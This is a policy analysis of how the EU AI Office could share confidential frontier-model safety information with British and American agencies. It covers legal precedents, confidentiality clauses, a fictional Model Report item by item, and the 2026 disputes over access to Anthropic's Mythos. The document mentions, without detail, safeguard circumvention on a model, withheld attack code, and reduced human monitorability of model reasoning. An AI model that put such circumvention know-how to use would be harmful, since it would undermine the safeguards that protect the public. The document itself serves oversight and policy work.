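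The 2013 agreement with Switzerland solved this problem. Under the Commission's proposed text, the two authorities may exchange evidence without the company's consent if both are investigating the same or related conduct. The request must be in writing, and the authority holding the evidence may refuse. The recipient may use the evidence only for the purpose stated in the request, and never to punish individuals. Neither side may pass on what a company confessed in return for leniency, or submitted in settlement talks, unless the company agrees.

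That exception would be useful for AI. The AI Office prefers dialogue to formal demands, and companies may say less if they expect the Office to pass everything on to the US government. An arrangement could require a company's consent before the Office shares information the company submitted voluntarily, but let the Office share incident reports that the law requires without consent.

The Swiss agreement took almost four years. The Council authorised talks in December 2010, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the signing of an Agreement with Switzerland* (2013), and the negotiators finished a year later. The two sides signed the agreement in May 2013, and the Council concluded it in October 2014, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion of an Agreement* (2014). Signing and approving the agreement took nearly three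 times as long as negotiating it. The two sides had similar laws, powers and penalties, which the Commission expected to make the agreement easier to use. The condition that both authorities investigate the same conduct would rule out AISI and CAISI, because they have no investigative powers. An AI agreement could instead require that both governments face the same danger.

The EU's arrangement with Canada on consumer product safety is a better model for everyday operation. Health Canada and the European Commission's *Administrative Arrangement on the exchange of information* (2019) gives Canadian officials daily access to selected EU alerts through a secure website with at most ten user accounts. The alerts contain summaries of test reports and risk assessments. Canadian officials can request the full documents on a particular product, and the Commission removes personal data before sending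 them. A member state that supplied an alert can ask the Commission not to share it.

The two departments signed in November 2018, two years after the EU and Canada signed CETA, the trade agreement that provided for this exchange. The exchange was still running in 2025, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement Regulatory Cooperation Forum* (2025).

Sending a summary first and the full report on request would suit AI too. The Canadian arrangement also offers some legal support for using a non-binding text, because the Commission used one to meet EU product-safety law's requirement for confidentiality provisions corresponding to the EU's own. But a binding treaty, CETA, backs that text, and the EU has no comparable trade agreement with the US. Information about the defences around a frontier model is also of more interest to spies than information about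 dangerous toys.

Canada could be an easy first partner for an AI arrangement as well. The European Commission and Government of Canada's *Arrangement on the Sharing of Non-Public Information*, a template from the 2000s, has blanks where any Commission department and any Canadian department can be named. It would need much stronger terms for AI, since it commits each side to little more than consultation before releasing the other's information.

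### Guaranteeing secrecy without a treaty

Article 78(5) requires a guarantee of confidentiality, but a text full of firm promises may count as a treaty, whatever its title. The EU's 2024 reply advises officials to avoid words such as "shall", "agree" and "undertake" in non-binding texts. The Canadian arrangement therefore repeatedly states what the two departments "intend" to do.

The FDA dealt with this by citing secrecy laws that already bound its staff: the Privacy Act, the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the Trade Secrets Act and a provision of US food and drug law. CAISI could cite all of these except the food and drug provision. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets without legal authority. In the UK, the Official Secrets Act 1989 can make it a crime to leak information that the government received in confidence from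 an international organisation.

An AI arrangement should list these laws and commit each side, at least politically, to reporting any change to them. This is the best answer to a company's objection that a non-binding text guarantees nothing. But secrecy laws mainly stop officials from leaking to outsiders. They are much less likely to stop one part of a government from showing a file to another, so the arrangement has to deal with that separately.

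### Freedom-of-information requests

**United States.** FOIA exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information qualifies as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The arrangement should therefore state that assurance explicitly. A safety finding with no commercial content may not qualify, but the government could classify it, since Executive Order 13526 covers information that foreign governments and international organisations supply in confidence. FOIA does not authorise agencies to withhold information from Congress.

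**United Kingdom.** Under section 27 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000, confidential information supplied by an international organisation is exempt from disclosure for as long as the terms of supply require secrecy. Written terms therefore help create the exemption, but a strong enough public interest in disclosure can override it. The Act sets no such override for section 41, which applies only if publication would let someone sue for breach of confidence.

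**European Union.** Regulation 1049/2001 covers the Commission's documents, including anything a foreign partner sends back. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would harm public security or international relations. It must also protect commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

The Commission therefore cannot promise absolute secrecy in return. In the declaration on the FDA's website, the EU bodies promise only to rely "in good faith" on any appropriate exceptions, while the FDA makes a much firmer promise. American negotiators may want more than the Commission can lawfully offer. The public can also request the arrangement itself, so duty officers' phone numbers should go in a separate document.

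Whichever law applies, the recipient should tell the AI Office about a request before answering it, claim every available exemption and give the Office time to object. The same should apply to demands from courts and parliaments, as far as the law allows.

### The other clauses

1. The arrangement should name the receiving department and list the staff who may read the files. Canada's limit of ten accounts is a sensible starting point.

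2. The permitted uses should be limited to assessing and reducing the danger described in the transfer. The text should rule out trade disputes, government purchasing decisions, help for domestic developers and offensive hacking. The AI Office could not easily detect a breach of the last of these, which is a good reason to withhold working attack methods.

3. Onward transfer needs the strictest wording, because Thurnherr and colleagues list ties to defence agencies among the differences between AISI and the AI Office. The clause could read: *The recipient intends to give the information to no other body, including intelligence and defence agencies and the staff of the head of government, without the AI Office's written consent for that document.* An annex could give advance consent for facts needed to stop an attack, such as an address to block. For other countries, the FDA has a useful rule: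 the EU bodies may normally pass its trade secrets only to national regulators that have their own arrangement with it.

4. Personal data should stay out wherever possible. An incident report may contain victims' names or users' conversations, and Regulation 2018/1725 restricts the Commission's transfers of such data. The Commission has found British data protection adequate, which makes transfers to the UK easier. Its decision on the US covers companies that join a certification scheme, not federal agencies. If personal data slip through, the Canadian model is to tell the other side immediately, destroy the record and replace it with a clean version.

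5. Storage rules should require encryption, a log of everyone who opens a file and immediate notice of any breach. For the description of a company's theft defences, read-only access to a server in Brussels would be safer than sending a copy.

6. The recipient should delete the information when the danger has passed and confirm this in writing. Archive laws may require a ministry to keep some records, as the Canadian arrangement recognises. Read-only access would reduce this problem too.

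7. The AI Office should tell the provider what it is sending, to whom and on what terms, before the transfer if possible and otherwise as soon as it safely can.

8. The AI Office should be able to suspend the exchange at once if the recipient breaks the terms. This is the main sanction in a non-binding text. The duty of secrecy should continue after the arrangement ends, and the arrangement should have no expiry date. The EU's medicines arrangement with Canada, signed in 2007, needed renewal in 2013 and again in 2020, when the parties made it permanent, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Canada* page.

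### The emergency procedure

The medicines regulators also have a precedent for listing contacts separately. In November 2018 the Commission's health department (DG SANTE) and Health Canada adopted their *Two-Way Alert Programme* (2018) and put the contacts in a separate document, the *List of Contact Points responsible for matters arising under CETA* (2018). An AI arrangement should do the same, so that officials can update a phone number without reopening the main text.

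The product-safety arrangement lists job titles and postal addresses, which remain valid when staff change but are of little use outside office hours. The AI list should name a duty officer, a deputy and a senior official who can approve a transfer on each side, with phone numbers that are answered at all hours. Under the 1991 competition agreement, officials may communicate by phone and confirm formal notifications in writing afterwards. The AI Office could likewise warn its partner by phone, provided it reveals no secrets on the call, and send confidential documents only after the senior official has approved the transfer.

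The FDA commitment includes an exception for emergencies. If the US authorities declare a public health emergency relevant to the information, the EU bodies may no longer need to use the exceptions that keep it secret. A similar clause for AI information could let the recipient publish defensive advice once the AI Office declares an emergency in writing. The clause should specify which facts the recipient may publish, because even an emergency would not justify releasing the whole file. It also cannot waive the conditions in Article 78(5).

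Both sides should rehearse the procedure with a fictional incident before they need it. A rehearsal would quickly show whether the recipient can open the encrypted file.

### When the information is classified

Under its security rules, the Commission must classify information if a leak could harm the interests of the EU or its member states and the information needs the protection of classification. The four levels are RESTRICTED, CONFIDENTIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. A test result that explains how to shut down a power grid could qualify. A training method whose leak would hurt only OpenAI normally wouldn't qualify, however valuable. The Commission should protect it as sensitive but unclassified information. If a government supplies classified information, the Commission must protect it at the corresponding level.

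The EU already has agreements on protecting classified information with the US, signed in 2007, and the UK, signed in December 2020, and similar ones with Canada and Australia. These agreements allow the Commission to send classified documents to the other government, but do not oblige it to. The recipient must give the documents equivalent protection, and needs the EU's consent to pass them to a third party or use them for another purpose. The UK, for example, could not forward a European document to the US without that consent. But the agreements bind whole governments, so they probably would not stop one American agency from showing a document to another agency that needed it and had cleared staff.

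For classified documents, these agreements probably qualify as the confidentiality arrangement that Article 78(5) requires, because they are binding and exist solely to protect secrecy. The recipient would still have to be a regulatory authority, and the agreements would not cover the unclassified secrets that make up most of a typical Model Report. Classifying an entire report just to bring it under the agreements would abuse the security rules, and a court would probably recognise that.

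Classification also slows sharing. Above RESTRICTED, readers need a security clearance, and both sides need approved computer systems. The UK no longer has a CONFIDENTIAL level and treats EU documents with that marking as SECRET. The engineers best able to fix a dangerous flaw may have no clearance. The AI Office should put classified details in a separate annex so that these engineers can read the rest of the document.

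## Choosing what to send, in what form, and when to hold back

Once the AI Office has a lawful way to share a file, it must decide how much to send. Usually the best choice is a short warning within hours, followed by a summary of the test results. The AI Office should send the full Model Report only to a recipient that can use it for something a summary would not allow. The official should decide fact by fact, because one Model Report can contain both a finding that helps protect people and the details an attacker would need.

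### Thurnherr's three tiers

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes two questions for deciding what the British and American institutes should give the other members of the international network of AI institutes. The first is whether the information is sensitive or proprietary, and the second is whether a leak could advance AI capabilities research or threaten national security. If both answers are no, the institute should share the information. If either is yes, it should keep the information from the network for now, though it might still give it to a trusted ally. The institute should decide less clear cases individually.

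- **Share by default:** standards for testing and risk management, testing software such as AISI's Inspect platform, definitions of an AI incident, and lessons about running an institute.
- **Judge case by case:** forecasts of what future models will be able to do, unfinished safety research, detailed testing methods, and test results for models already on the market.
- **Share only under high trust:** test results for unreleased models, access to those models, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, and proprietary information such as model weights and training methods.

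The case-by-case tier contains information that is useful but risky to share. A forecast that the next model will be good at designing toxins helps governments prepare, but it may also give a criminal a reason to break into the company. Testing methods describe how to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, so anyone who reads them can try the same.

By these criteria, hardly anything confidential in the AI Office's files qualifies for sharing by default. A Framework's estimates of when dangerous capabilities will arrive are forecasts, so they need a case-by-case decision. So do the test results in a Model Report once the model is on sale, but the report's details of training methods and theft defences require high trust. A detailed report of a break-in at a company also requires high trust, although Thurnherr thinks a less detailed version could go to the network. Whistleblower tips are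 not on her list, but they also require high trust because of the danger to the source.

Thurnherr was writing for two institutes that depend on companies' goodwill, and she expects that goodwill to matter less if the institutes gain the power to compel disclosure. The AI Office already has that power, so it can be somewhat bolder. It would also usually write to a single government, which is easier to trust than a network.

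Her scheme's main weakness in an emergency is that both questions are about the risk of sharing. She assumes that sharing would do some good but does not ask how much, which is reasonable for routine exchanges. But if thieves have copied a model's weights, other governments need to know about the theft immediately so that they can look for the stolen copy, even though a detailed account belongs in the high-trust tier. The AI Office should therefore also ask what the information would let the recipient do this week that it could not do otherwise.

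### Seven forms of transfer

A finding can reach another government in at least seven forms. The times below, counted from the decision to send, are rough estimates for an office that has prepared.

| Form | What the recipient can do with it | Speed | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning without secrets | Disconnect equipment, alert hospitals or utilities, call the company | Hours | That the danger exists, and perhaps whose model is behind it |
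| Summary of test results | Judge how serious the danger is and plan its own tests | One or two days | The model's strengths, which could guide attackers and competitors |
| Redacted Model Report | Check much of the company's reasoning | Several days or more | Anything the redactor missed |
| Full Model Report | Look for weak points in the evidence and the safeguards | Hours to send, much longer to digest | Everything, including training methods and theft defences |
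| Supervised reading | Check particular claims and ask questions | One or two days, including travel | What the readers remember |
| Joint evaluation | Confirm or refute the danger with new evidence | Days if both sides have access to the model, otherwise weeks | Testing methods, including ways round the safeguards |
| Disclosure by the provider | Use the provider's own account and question its engineers | Hours, if the provider is willing | Whatever the provider sends, but nothing from the AI Office's files |

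A warning should describe the capability in plain words and not rely on the company's own danger levels. A Japanese official would learn little from hearing that a model had "reached High". *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) points out that published thresholds differ substantially between developers, and that there is no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one.

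Deciding whether to name the model is harder. In TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed that companies disclose when they first observe a major new capability, but not how they achieved it. The US institute could publish the news without naming the company. A warning should also report the capability but not the method. Leaving out the model's name works only if the advice doesn't depend on the model, such as advice to screen orders for synthetic DNA more strictly. An engineer who has to block one model's access to a network needs to know which one. Experts might guess the company anyway, because there are so few leading developers.

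Redaction is slow because someone has to understand every page well enough to see what an attacker could use. A small team would often do better to write a new summary. Signatories of the *Code of Practice* (2025) have committed to publishing summarised versions of their Frameworks and Model Reports where necessary, so some of the text may already be public.

Sending the full report is worth the risk only if the recipient has staff who can read it critically. AISI has them, but CAISI, despite its expertise, has very few people. IFP, a US think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. Until something like that happens, a phone call between testers may help CAISI more than a long document.

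Supervised reading is underrated, since two AISI experts could spend an afternoon in Brussels reading the most dangerous pages and learn whether the finding is sound without taking a copy. A joint evaluation is better if the AI Office doubts the finding, because all the other forms pass on existing evidence. Disclosure by the provider is often the easiest option, but the AI Office should check with the other government that it has received the provider's account.

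### The case for sharing early

A model can cause harm in many countries at once, and other governments can do things that the AI Office cannot. They can get utilities to patch their software, test the model against locally used equipment, prepare hospitals, or press the company to restrict the model outside the EU. Most of these measures take days or weeks to arrange.

Some forecasters expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, within a few years, and argue more broadly against developing it in secret. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made this case in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. In 2025 he guessed that companies typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists, and he expected them to keep AGI secret for longer. A few dozen people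 would then have to work out whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks such a small group would probably misjudge the danger.

He used to favour secrecy because he expected openness to make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway. He prefers a compromise in which the public knows what the latest systems can do and scientists can study them, but terrorists cannot get the weights.

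*Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh's guest post for the AI Futures Project, applies the argument to the US government. Marsh wrote that only a handful of people across its three branches understood what was going on in 2025, and proposed a small joint committee of Congress that could demand confidential information from the companies. Marsh prefers Congress partly because its members are so varied, which makes it harder for one faction to exploit the information.

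The group has since gone further with a plan, reported in Axios' *First look* (2026), to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by forcing AI companies to be more transparent. Under the version the group favours, nearly all frontier research would become public while the model weights stayed locked in data centres. The group guesses, very roughly, that about two-thirds of algorithmic advances would leak under this version, compared with 14% under the most secretive alternative that still allows research. It accepts the leaks because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects.

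These proposals are mainly about the public and the US government, and publishing nearly everything would clearly breach Article 78. But the argument against leaving the decision to a tiny group also applies to the AI Office. If only the company and three officials in Brussels have seen a worrying test result, one of them may misread it without anyone noticing. Asking a few testers at AISI for a second opinion would be an easy safeguard.

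### The case for restraint

Every recipient is another place a document can leak from. Thurnherr notes that leaked test results can steer attackers and competitors towards research they would not otherwise have thought promising. A company could lose its lead if its training method leaked. Even an accurate warning may drive away customers, and if the AI Office later withdrew the warning, the company would have no obvious way to win them back.

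The recipient itself may also misuse the information. An intelligence service that learns how a model breaks into industrial equipment may want to use the method before the manufacturer fixes the flaw, even if the confidentiality arrangement forbids it.

AI Futures Project responds to the worry about leaks by arguing that rival states will find out anyway. The Manhattan Project kept its secrets from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. This argument is persuasive for governments with good spies, and when the secret is only that a model can do something. It is much weaker for criminal groups, which have fewer spies, and for working attack code, which anyone who gets it can use immediately. The AI Office should therefore quickly tell other governments what a model can do, but be very slow to share attack methods.

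Early evidence can also be wrong. If a water company shuts down its pumps because of a test that turns out to be faulty, it may ignore the next warning. But waiting for certainty would defeat the purpose of a warning. The AI Office can reduce the problem by stating how confident it is, what it has not yet checked and when it will send an update. It can also match the advice to the evidence, for example by asking utilities to prepare a manual backup before it asks them to disconnect anything.

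### Whether providers would tell the AI Office less

Companies may become less open if they expect their confidential information to be shared. Thurnherr warns that they might withhold information from an institute that shares too widely, especially if the institute cannot compel them to disclose it or doesn't know what to ask for. The AI Office can compel disclosure, but that power doesn't help it obtain information it doesn't suspect exists.

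The best evidence for this worry comes from aviation. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration invited pilots to report safety problems, including their own mistakes. Many pilots distrusted the scheme because the same agency could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. It removes identifying details before passing on the lessons and has received well over a million reports.

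Cartel enforcement provides similar evidence. A company that confesses to a cartel can escape a fine, yet the number of confessions fell sharply in many countries after about 2015. Competition lawyers often attribute this partly to the growing risk that the cartel's victims would sue, although there are other explanations.

Drug companies, by contrast, still submit their data and admit inspectors even though EU and US regulators share inspection reports, because they cannot sell a medicine without approval.

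AI providers are somewhere between pilots and drug companies. The law requires them to report, but they can sell a model in the EU without the AI Office's approval, and they have some choice over how much detail they give. Sharing would probably have little effect on the facts that a provider must report. It could do more to discourage informal conversations and voluntary accounts of near misses, which are the AI Office's best chance of hearing about a danger early.

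None of these cases is a direct test of sharing with foreign governments. But pilots and cartel members mainly feared punishment and lawsuits rather than having more people read their reports. A firm ban on using the information against providers may therefore do more to keep them open than limiting the number of recipients. The AI Office could also offer providers something in return, such as the other government's test results or information about attacks on the providers' networks.

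Companies may become less forthcoming even if the AI Office shares nothing. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) wrote that voluntary information-sharing between AI companies and the US government already faces hurdles, and it expects these arrangements to prove insufficient as companies have more to lose from transparency. In that case, the AI Office would have withheld information from its allies to keep companies forthcoming, and they would have become less so anyway.

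### What providers have promised to tell governments

The AI Office would rarely need to warn governments if companies reliably did so themselves, but the companies' promises are mostly vague. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) quotes a 2023 promise by companies to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. The promise has no deadline and doesn't specify which governments would receive the information.

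Companies' published safety policies are more specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, including one on sharing information with governments and other companies. Seven of the 12 scored 25% or less on that criterion. These companies typically wrote that they "may" or "aim to" share information, or mentioned outsiders only as a source of advice.

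- **Anthropic** (90%) promised to notify a US government body if a model needed more than its ASL-2 protections, a relatively low level in its safety scale. It also promised to tell AI institutes and an industry group about worrying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities.
- **G42** (90%), a company based in the United Arab Emirates, promised to share threat intelligence with industry and more detailed information with the Emirati government.
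- **Amazon** (75%) described sharing threats with government agencies and other developers.
- **Google DeepMind** (50%) listed what it would share, but only with "appropriate government authorities". It aims to tell them if a model reaches one of its critical levels and poses a material risk to public safety.
- **OpenAI** (10%) mentioned working with governments without specifying what it would tell them.

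The two highest scorers both promised to inform their home government. A British official might hear from Anthropic about a model that helps with biological weapons, because the promise includes AI institutes, but has less reason to expect notice of one that can break into power grids. Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' written commitments, not whether the companies kept them. Anthropic has since published a third version of its policy, which dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, so anyone relying on the notification promise should check the current text.

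OpenAI has since argued in its proposal for a US federal framework that effective governance "requires visibility into how frontier capabilities are evolving", partly to judge whether countries need to coordinate. The AI Office could quote this when it asks OpenAI to inform another government.

### A fictional Model Report, item by item

Suppose a fictional American provider, Orrin Labs, released a model called Orrin 5 last month. Its updated Model Report shows that the model can, without human help, find and exploit flaws in the controllers that run water treatment plants. Nobody has attacked a plant yet. In this example, the Commission has a valid confidentiality arrangement with the British science department, and AISI's staff may read what the department receives. The tiers in the table are Thurnherr's, and the last column accounts for urgency.

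| Item in the Model Report | Tier | What the AI Office should do |
|---|---|---|
| Model's name, versions and release date | Share by default | Put them in the warning |
| Description of intended behaviour | Share by default if public | Send a link, and leave out any unpublished instructions to the model |
| Finding that the model can take over water-plant controllers | Case by case | Put it in the warning today, without the method |
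| Test scores and comparison with human experts | Case by case | Send a summary that explains how the company ran the tests |
| Sample outputs, including working attack code | High trust | Keep them in Brussels, and let two AISI testers read them under supervision |
| Known ways round the safeguards | High trust | Tell AISI that the safeguards can fail, but not how |
| Argument that the remaining risks are acceptable | Case by case | Send the passages on cyberattacks if AISI asks for them |
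| Outside evaluator's report | High trust | Ask the evaluator to send its own copy, if its contract allows |
| Defences against theft | High trust | Withhold them |
| Development plans for the next six months | High trust | Withhold them, but ask Orrin Labs to tell AISI if a stronger version is due soon |
| Scaling law that makes training cheaper | High trust | Withhold it |
| Sign that humans can no longer follow the model's reasoning as well | Case by case | Include it in the summary, because it affects how testers should monitor the model |

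The description of intended behaviour is easy to share because some developers already publish theirs. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* gives OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude as examples.

The attack code is the hardest item to decide on. AISI needs to know that it works, and can confirm this through supervised reading. The manufacturer of the controllers needs the details of the flaw to fix it, and the simplest solution is for Orrin Labs to report them directly. Sending the code to several governments would create more copies without speeding up the repair.

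If someone then began attacking water plants, some of these decisions would change. British network defenders might need parts of the attack code to recognise it on their own systems, so the AI Office should be ready to release those parts to named people. It should still withhold the scaling law, which would not help anyone protect a water plant.

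## Handling political opposition in Washington, London and Brussels

A transfer that satisfies Article 78(5) and contains only what the recipient needs can still fail for political reasons. The US government objects to foreign regulators holding American companies' secrets. The UK relies on those companies, and on the White House's tolerance, to test new models. Many Europeans doubt that the EU should help a government that cut off the EU's access to a leading model in June 2026.

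None of these governments needs a formal veto to block sharing. Where there is no confidentiality arrangement, the main substitute is the provider's consent, and a call from the White House may be enough to make a provider withhold it.

### American objections to EU rules since 2025

The Trump administration's basic complaint is that the EU uses its digital rules to fine and direct American companies. At the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and said the US would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

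Ten days later, President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs over foreign taxes, fines and rules that target those companies. One of his complaints was that such rules expose sensitive American information to potentially hostile foreign regulators. The AI Office had no Model Reports at the time, but the complaint applies well to them.

In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the draft Code of Practice. The Commission published the Code anyway, and most of the large American developers signed it. By signing, they accepted that the AI Office will see their confidential information, but they did not agree to let the Office share it with anyone else.

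In February 2025 the US House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed eight technology companies for their communications with foreign governments, and in July it published a report that used non-public material from a Commission workshop. The committee was investigating online speech and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on internet platforms, but it could also subpoena a provider's own copy of whatever it sent to the AI Office. A confidentiality arrangement between governments would not prevent this.

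In August 2025, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer law, warned large technology companies that weakening Americans' privacy or data security to satisfy foreign governments could break US law. A provider might cite the warning if an incident report contained American users' conversations, which is another reason to remove personal data before a transfer.

The trade threats grew over the same year. In August, the EU and the US promised in a joint statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". Within days, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. In December, after the Commission had fined X €120 million, the US trade office threatened to restrict European service companies and named Mistral AI among those that had enjoyed free access to the American market. The State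 Department then imposed visa bans on five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the AI Act when the Commission proposed it.

The fine and the visa bans concerned online platforms, and nobody has yet punished a European official over AI safety. But an official asked to sign a transfer of OpenAI's secrets to a third government might reasonably fear a visa ban like Breton's.

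Most of these objections are about rules that cost American companies money or affect what Americans can read online. A warning that helps stop a cyberattack does neither. The US government would probably welcome a European file on a Chinese model, and would object most strongly if the AI Office sent secrets about an American model to a third country.

### The dispute over access to models in 2026

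In 2026 the US government began to control foreign access to American models itself. The dispute over access started with Mythos, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April Anthropic gave selected organisations, most of them American, a preview of the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. The EU had no access, although heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* noted that the UK's AISI had been able to test the model.

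In May OpenAI offered its own cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to European companies, governments and EU bodies including the AI Office, according to Quartz (2026). Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that the talks with Anthropic were at a "different stage". IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, said that Anthropic had declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier said that the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August.

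Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco in late May to ask Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Anthropic then offered ENISA access, and the two began discussing how the agency would keep the model secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

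The offer lasted only days. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and the related but more heavily safeguarded Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the US and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

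The government was concerned that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which could let adversaries use the model for hacking. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept the older preview while ENISA lost its access. On 26 June the US government restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of trusted organisations, all American. It had also asked OpenAI to limit its next release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,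 telling staff that this was "not our preferred long term model".

The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. But the government kept a say over Mythos. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cited a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners allowed to use their cyber models. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

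ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, three months after the first selected partners. The agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic by then had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency still could not access.

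Two weeks later, on 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK's AISI until the US had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the administration wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners got the models. A senior official said this was policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

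Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, saying that the model was available only to a set of American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that the request also seemed to affect Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September.

It is reasonable for a government to want to patch its own power grid before more people can use a hacking tool. But the policy may not have been as settled as the official suggested, since AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards alongside the US government in the weeks before its June launch.

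On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) called the reversal a big win for the UK, and The Straits Times interpreted it as a softer American stance on international safety work. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented. The administration had made its original request without a published rule, so it could presumably make another request just as easily.

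### Who controls information about American models

The dispute was about using the models, and none of the American measures is known to have stopped a company from sending the AI Office a Model Report. The Office kept its legal right to documents and incident reports, but the events of 2026 weakened its practical position in two ways.

The US can keep a model off the European market, and much of the AI Office's authority depends on a model being there. If a provider offers Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, it can argue that it does not yet have to give the Office a Model Report. An American restriction on foreign access could therefore keep both the model and the information about it from the Office, unless the provider uses the model for products it sells in Europe or is preparing to release it there.

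The companies also complied with an informal request. A provider must give the AI Office any report that the AI Act requires, even if the White House objects, but it can lawfully refuse to let the Office forward that report to the UK. A White House request would therefore be most effective when the Office seeks the provider's consent to forward a report, because the Office cannot legally compel the provider to agree.

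The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* argued in May that European regulators depended on companies volunteering access. They became less dependent in August, when the AI Office gained the power to demand access for evaluations. Still, the Commission attributed ENISA's access in September to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic rather than to any legal order.

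ENISA's access to Mythos 5 may itself be useful for sharing information. The agency is testing it under terms agreed with Anthropic, so those terms probably matter more than Article 78 to whether it can tell the British about a finding. Anyone negotiating such access in future should ask for permission to share urgent safety findings with named foreign agencies, because that permission is much easier to get before the findings exist.

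### Whether US controls follow information into European files

American export law also applies outside the US. If an item of US origin is subject to the rules, sending it from Belgium to the UK counts as a "reexport" and may need an American licence. The June order required a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the Mythos and Fable models, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown.

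The order applied to the models, not to documents about them. To reach a Model Report, the US government would have to treat the report as controlled "technology", which the export statute defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, software or other technology. Different parts of the file would fare differently:

- A training method or a detailed description of the model's architecture could qualify, because it helps someone build a similar model.
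- A finding that the model can break into water plants probably would not, because it doesn't help anyone build or run the model.
- Attack methods are harder to classify. The US controls some technology for developing intrusion software, but exempts vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response.
- Information that anyone may freely read is generally outside the rules, so a published warning should be safe.

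The items most exposed to export controls are thus largely the ones that the AI Office should withhold anyway.

The legal basis for the June order is also shaky. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also said in three earlier opinions that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not have had that power in June. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but a court may decline to rule now that the order has ended.

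The order was effective despite its weak legal authority, because Anthropic complied the same day. The department issued it as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department regularly sends such letters about chip exports to China and does not publish them. A provider could receive one about its safety documents without the AI Office knowing.

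The US government would struggle to enforce any of this against the Commission, which would not accept that American law governs its files. Article 78(5) requires compliance with international and trade agreements, not with domestic American rules. The provider would face the pressure instead. For example, the Commerce Department could allow a company to send technical documents to the AI Office on condition that the Office does not share them. If the Office then sent them to the UK, it might not break EU law, but the company could lose its licence to send the next report.

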